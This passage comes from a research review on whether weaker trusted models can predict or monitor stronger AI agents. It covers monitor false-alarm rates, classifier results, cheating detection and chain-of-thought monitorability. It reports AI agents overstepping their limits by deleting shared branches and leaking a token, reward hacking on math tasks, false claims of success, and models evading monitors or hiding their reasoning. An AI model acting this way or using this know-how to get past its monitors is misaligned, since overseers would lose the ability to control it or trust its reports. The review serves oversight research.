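They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The agent attempted a batch of tasks, and the system cut the record of each attempt just before every tool call. The same model then guessed the missing call. A guess scored zero if it named the wrong tool. Otherwise, each argument earned partial credit based on the words it shared with the real argument.

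The training alternated between four updates that rewarded success on the tasks and eight that rewarded good predictions. Switching after every update gave an average accuracy of 31.8% on the three search sets, compared with 55.2% for the four-and-eight schedule. The full training raised average accuracy over all five sets to 61.2% for Qwen3-4B and 66.3% for Qwen3.5-4B. The agents' success on the tasks rose by one or two points compared with the original models.

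Part of the improvement may have come from a change in the agent. The final test compared predictions with the trained agent's own calls, and training may have made those calls more uniform and so easier to guess. Testing the trained predictor on the original agent's calls would show how much it had learned about predicting them.

Some of the skill at prediction carried over to other tasks. After Qwen3-4B was trained on search questions, its accuracy in predicting its own calls on the airline tasks rose from 35.6% to 45.6%, but its success rate on those tasks fell from 21.6% to 17.6%. The version in the main results had a prediction accuracy of 68.0%.

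### Guessing before the reply arrives

Some systems save time by predicting even earlier, before the customer or website has replied. The predictor then has to guess both the reply and the agent's next action, which makes low scores harder to interpret. A wrong prediction may mean the customer was unpredictable, even if the agent's action was easy to predict from the real message.

In the shopping experiment by Ye and colleagues, the predictor guessed the customer's next message and then the tool calls the agent would make in response. The predictors were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with various amounts of reasoning. Between 22% and 38% of the calls were right, depending on the predictor. Stronger models did better, and combining guesses from two models did better still.

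Ye and colleagues' web-search experiment ranked the predictors differently. GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed what a Wikipedia request would return, and the agent used the guess to choose its next call. With three guesses, this matched the agent's actual next call up to 46% of the time. Stronger predictors often did worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to their more varied and detailed search phrases. This explanation is slightly puzzling because, in their description, the agent writes the searches, not the predictor. If it is right, scoring by exact match can rank a better predictor below a worse one.

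### Memory of past tasks

A predictor can also learn from earlier tasks without any change to the model. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini three kinds of memory: statistics on which action usually follows which, excerpts from similar past tasks, and warnings about errors it often made. The table shows its single-guess accuracy without memory and with the best combination of memory types for each set of tasks.

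| Tasks | Agent | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | GPT-5-mini | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | GPT-5-mini | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | GPT-5.4 | 20.5% | 27.5% |

Memory added 4 to 7 points, far less than training did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger agent than Qwen3-32B, and because on the last two sets the predictor also had to guess the reply from the customer or Wikipedia. On websites, some arguments are numbers that identify buttons and links on a particular page, which are hard to predict from past tasks.

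Memory helped much more on two sets of tasks where the predictor guessed only the environment's reply. Accuracy rose from 16.3% to 40.0% on simulated household chores and from 17.6% to 33.8% on planning puzzles. These gains show that the environments were repetitive, but they don't show whether the agent's decisions were.

More capable predictors were not always better, and the ranking of the three predictors changed from task to task. Without memory, GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest, did best on customer service. It was right about 24% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4-mini and 13% for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.4-mini led with about 31%, and GPT-5.4-nano was last with 19%. On WebArena, GPT-5.4-nano scored about 7%, far behind GPT-4.1-mini.

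Successful runs were easier to predict than failed ones. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini predicted 26.7% of GPT-5.4's actions on HotpotQA questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly and 12.7% on those it got wrong. On customer service tasks, the figures were 14.9% and 7.8%. As with token prediction, hard tasks may cause both the failures and the poor predictions.

### Coding agents and long tasks

No published experiment seems to have measured how accuracy changes with the capability gap when a small model predicts a frontier agent's actions on coding or computer tasks that last for hours. The tasks above are mostly short, and many have a limited set of tools. Long coding tasks could be harder to predict because the agent writes whole commands and pieces of code. But these tasks also contain routine steps, such as rerunning tests after a change, that may be easy to guess.

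Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *TomasuLLM*. They built a system that guesses a coding agent's next tool calls and runs them in isolated copies of the agent's workspace. The predictor can be a small finetuned model. A second model predicts what each tool will return, so the system can keep guessing before the tool finishes. They tested the system on three sets of tasks, including SWE-Marathon, whose published runs by Claude and Codex agents average 266 actions and more than two and a half hours of waiting for tools.

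The system can save time by reading files and running tests early, but it never runs a guessed edit to a file, because the text of an edit depends on what the agent has read. It made the agent 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. This speedup depends on how slow the tools are as well as how good the guesses are, so it does not show how often the predictor was right.

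Some of a coding agent's actions may be predictable without much understanding of the code. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 499 attempts to find the files relevant to a reported problem. The file paths that had just appeared in the agent's tool results were the best predictor of its next action, and links between files in the code were less useful. The study did not use a language model to make the predictions, but a small model could read the same paths in the agent's record.

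A small model can also help by predicting whether an agent's next step will fail, rather than what the step will be. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a small open-weight model made this estimate from a coding agent's record. Using the estimates to decide whether to run a step cut the rate of failed calls by 6 to 8 percentage points. The method also worked on a closed-source agent, whose internals the small model had no access to.

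## Whether a weaker monitor must predict the model it watches

A developer that doesn't fully trust its strongest model may have a weaker one review what it does. The weaker model is a *trusted monitor* if the developer judges it unlikely to act against its operators, for example because it can't plan and hide serious harm. It also costs less to run on every action. The monitor usually reads the user's request, the record of the task so far and the stronger model's proposed action, and in some systems it also reads that model's reasoning. It then gives the action a suspicion score, and if the score is high enough, the system blocks the action or sends it to a person.

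Classifying a proposed action differs from forecasting it because the monitor can already read the action. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete old branches from the copy of a project on a laptop, and the agent proposes to delete one from the shared server. A small model might never have predicted that command, but it can still classify it as going beyond the request.

An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for a monitor. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks, of which qwen3.7-plus solved 290 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 113. UI-TARS declared failure 142 times, and qwen3.7-plus never did. On the tasks it failed, qwen3.7-plus wrongly claimed success 90% of the time (64 of 71), compared with 48% for UI-TARS (118 of 248). The stronger agent made fewer false claims in total, but its failures were harder to spot from its reports. The two agents come from different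 developers, so differences in training may explain this pattern better than capability does.

### Surprise as an alarm

A developer could have the weaker model predict each action and raise an alarm whenever the agent does something else. But untrained small models often exactly match only a quarter or less of an agent's ordinary actions. A predictor that matches 25% of them would raise 7,500 false alarms over 10,000 ordinary actions. If the agent also took one harmful action that the predictor didn't predict, only one of the 7,501 alarms would be correct.

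Harmful actions can also be easy to predict. A shop's agent might routinely issue refunds without checking the return deadline, and a predictor trained on its past actions would expect the next improper refund and so would not flag it. Better prediction makes this problem worse, since a perfect predictor would never flag anything.

Raising the alarm only for very improbable actions would reduce false alarms. However, a harmless web search can be improbable just because the agent could have worded it in many ways.

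A monitor does have to predict an action's effects. It must recognize that a command will erase a database, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would write that command. The capability gap matters here because a stronger model may take actions whose effects a weaker one cannot work out.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which one in 10,000, or 100, are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are true. In general, if a share *b* of actions is bad, and the monitor flags a share *r* of the bad actions and a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are true is

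*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching every bad action would raise this share only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

This problem doesn't show up in a test with many bad actions. If half the actions in a test set were bad, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Its *F1 score*, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of bad actions caught, would be 0.94, compared with 0.02 when one action in 10,000 is bad.

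A second monitor can help by checking every alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, the two together would catch 81 of the 100 bad actions and raise about 100 false alarms, so 45% of the alarms would be true. The real benefit is probably smaller, because models tend to share errors.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a two-stage check of this kind. Anthropic introduced it after incidents that included agents deleting shared branches because they misread an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the agent would send each tool call through the classifier by default on individual and team plans. The technology blog gu-log (2026) lists Anthropic's test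 results.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial cases of data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The added stage cut false alarms by a factor of 21 but more than doubled the misses. Even so, if one tool call in 10,000 were overeager, only about 2% of the alarms would be true. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only interrupts the agent, but not if a person has to investigate each one. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

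The classifier did much worse in an outside test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it blocked 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (19.0%) and 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%), which is no better than blocking actions at random. Such cases are difficult because the monitor has to know what the user has allowed, and a more capable monitor might not know that either.

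OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents, but with a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The monitor reviews the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest severity. That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, so the false-alarm rate at that severity must be far below 1%. The count doesn't show how much the monitor missed. A strong monitor avoids the capability gap, but it may share the faults of the agents it reviews, especially if they run on the same model.

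*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning, warns that a monitor's accuracy alone does not show whether it will prevent harm. A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions is of little use if the 10% it misses include the worst ones.

### Detecting models that cheat on mathematics problems

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested how detection depends on the strength of the monitor and of the model it watches. They trained eight models on mathematics problems that the models could pass without solving, either because the prompt gave away the correct answer (four models) or because the scoring program accepted any negative number (the other four). The researchers identified cheating by checking whether a response still passed without the loophole, or whether the model failed when the prompt gave a wrong answer.

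Three monitors from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, then read the responses and judged whether each one had really solved the problem. Larger monitors did better against every target, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion one despite being five times the size.

Cheating was harder to catch in stronger targets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to those models' written reasoning, which looked more like a real solution. The stronger targets may also have cheated less often, which could explain part of the decline because the results are reported as F1 scores, and these tend to fall when cheating is rarer.

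The experiment mostly paired monitors with weaker targets. The targets were substantially smaller than the largest monitor, though the 7-billion-parameter monitor was tested on at least one larger target, Qwen2.5-14B. Detection improved with stronger monitors and worsened with stronger targets, but the results provide little evidence about what happens when the target is much stronger than the monitor.

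Wang and colleagues also developed a method that needs no outside monitor. They cut off the target's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately, and measured how often the early answers passed. A model copying a leaked answer can pass almost from the start, whereas solving the problem usually takes most of the model's reasoning. On mathematics problems with leaked answers, the method reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 for a 3-billion-parameter target, while the 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, the method scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

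This method treats an answer that becomes predictable too early as a sign of cheating, which is almost the reverse of flagging outputs that are hard to predict. It works only if the developer can stop and restart the target's reasoning, and only on tasks that require real reasoning.

### Weak judges of strong models' answers

Checking an answer can take much less ability than finding it. Someone who could not find the prime factors of 8,633 can easily check the answer "89 and 97" by multiplying them. The limit on prediction by imitation does not apply to a judge that can check answers this way.

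In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how far this advantage goes. Each of 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) judged answers from all 15. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

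Most judges accepted most of the correct answers, whichever model had written them. Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to recognise. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

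Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge accepts all its correct answers. A judge that rejects 68% of the wrong answers reduces the share of errors among the accepted answers from 10% to 3.4%, while one that rejects 17% reduces it only to 8.4%.

Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and may share errors, which may also have contributed to the 17%. But nearly all the judges, including those from other families, showed the same decline.

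More capable judges were more accurate overall, but the benefit depended on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly rose. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was not much more useful than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most errors.

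The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, which has the same weakness as prediction by imitation. In 39.1% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. A weak monitor may therefore end up predicting the target's answer, even though it doesn't have to in principle.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found further evidence that a judge's own ability matters. All eleven judges in the study were more accurate on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Each judge was compared with itself, so the result can't be explained by stronger models being better at everything, but question difficulty could explain it, because easy questions may be easier both to answer and to judge.

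*Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks, though it tested models checking their own work, not a weaker model checking a stronger one. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged whether each of their own steps was correct. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. A verifier that approved every step would score exactly the share written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

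### Overseers and opponents in games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how each side benefits from greater capability in four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI in a role-played story.

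They gave every model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. With ratings *E*₁ for the overseer and *E*₂ for the opponent, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9.1% chance. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

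| Game | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable opponent | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Little change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Little change | 9.4% |

The last column estimates the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of success. A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right half the time, which makes the Debate figure less encouraging.

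The ratings in Backdoor Code mix detection with programming skill, because an opponent also loses if its program doesn't work. More capable opponents won more often because more of their programs worked, so the ratings seem to show that a wider gap makes detection harder. But among working programs, theirs were no better at getting past the inspector. This differs from the results for mathematics answers, perhaps because the flaws in the programs were simple enough that people often found them obvious.

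Wargames shows that the starting odds also matter. The overseer gained more from capability than the opponent did, yet the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games, probably because the story favoured the opponent from the start. The games are also artificial, and skill at acting out an escape may not carry over to a real one.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A weaker monitor may partly make up for its lower capability by reading the agent's reasoning. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test so that the rest of the tests pass, the monitor can see the problem without understanding the code. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped weaker predictors more than stronger ones.

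Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed two measures of whether reasoning is suitable for monitoring. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person needs to reach the same output. They had a language model rate the reasoning of several frontier models on difficult tasks, and both measures were high. Emmons and colleagues note that the ratings describe a model's normal behaviour and do not replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring. A rating from a capable model also doesn't show that a much weaker monitor could follow the same text.

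A monitor may be unable to judge reasoning even when it is readable. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions, even though it could read every line of them. A stated intention to break a rule is much easier to recognise than an overlooked case in a long proof, so reading the reasoning is probably more useful to a weak monitor for catching deliberate misconduct than for catching honest mistakes.

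Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor only if the model has to write the relevant part down. When Wang and colleagues disguised a leaked answer so that the model needed several steps of calculation to recover it, the model wrote out those steps, which let the 72-billion-parameter monitor catch the cheating. When the prompt stated the answer directly, the model had nothing to work out and the monitor did poorly.

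Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it said the reasoning remained legible and informative. Training that penalises particular content in the reasoning can make monitoring even harder by teaching a model to leave out its intentions.

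The loss would matter in practice. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would probably have caught a hacking incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report the share of harmful behaviour that their monitors miss, and how much better the monitors do when they see the reasoning than when they see only the actions. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published only some of the five indicators they propose.

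Reporting the benefit of reasoning separately for weaker and stronger monitors would test whether reasoning can make up for a capability gap. If it can, weaker monitors should benefit more than stronger ones, and their disadvantage should shrink even when the target is much more capable.
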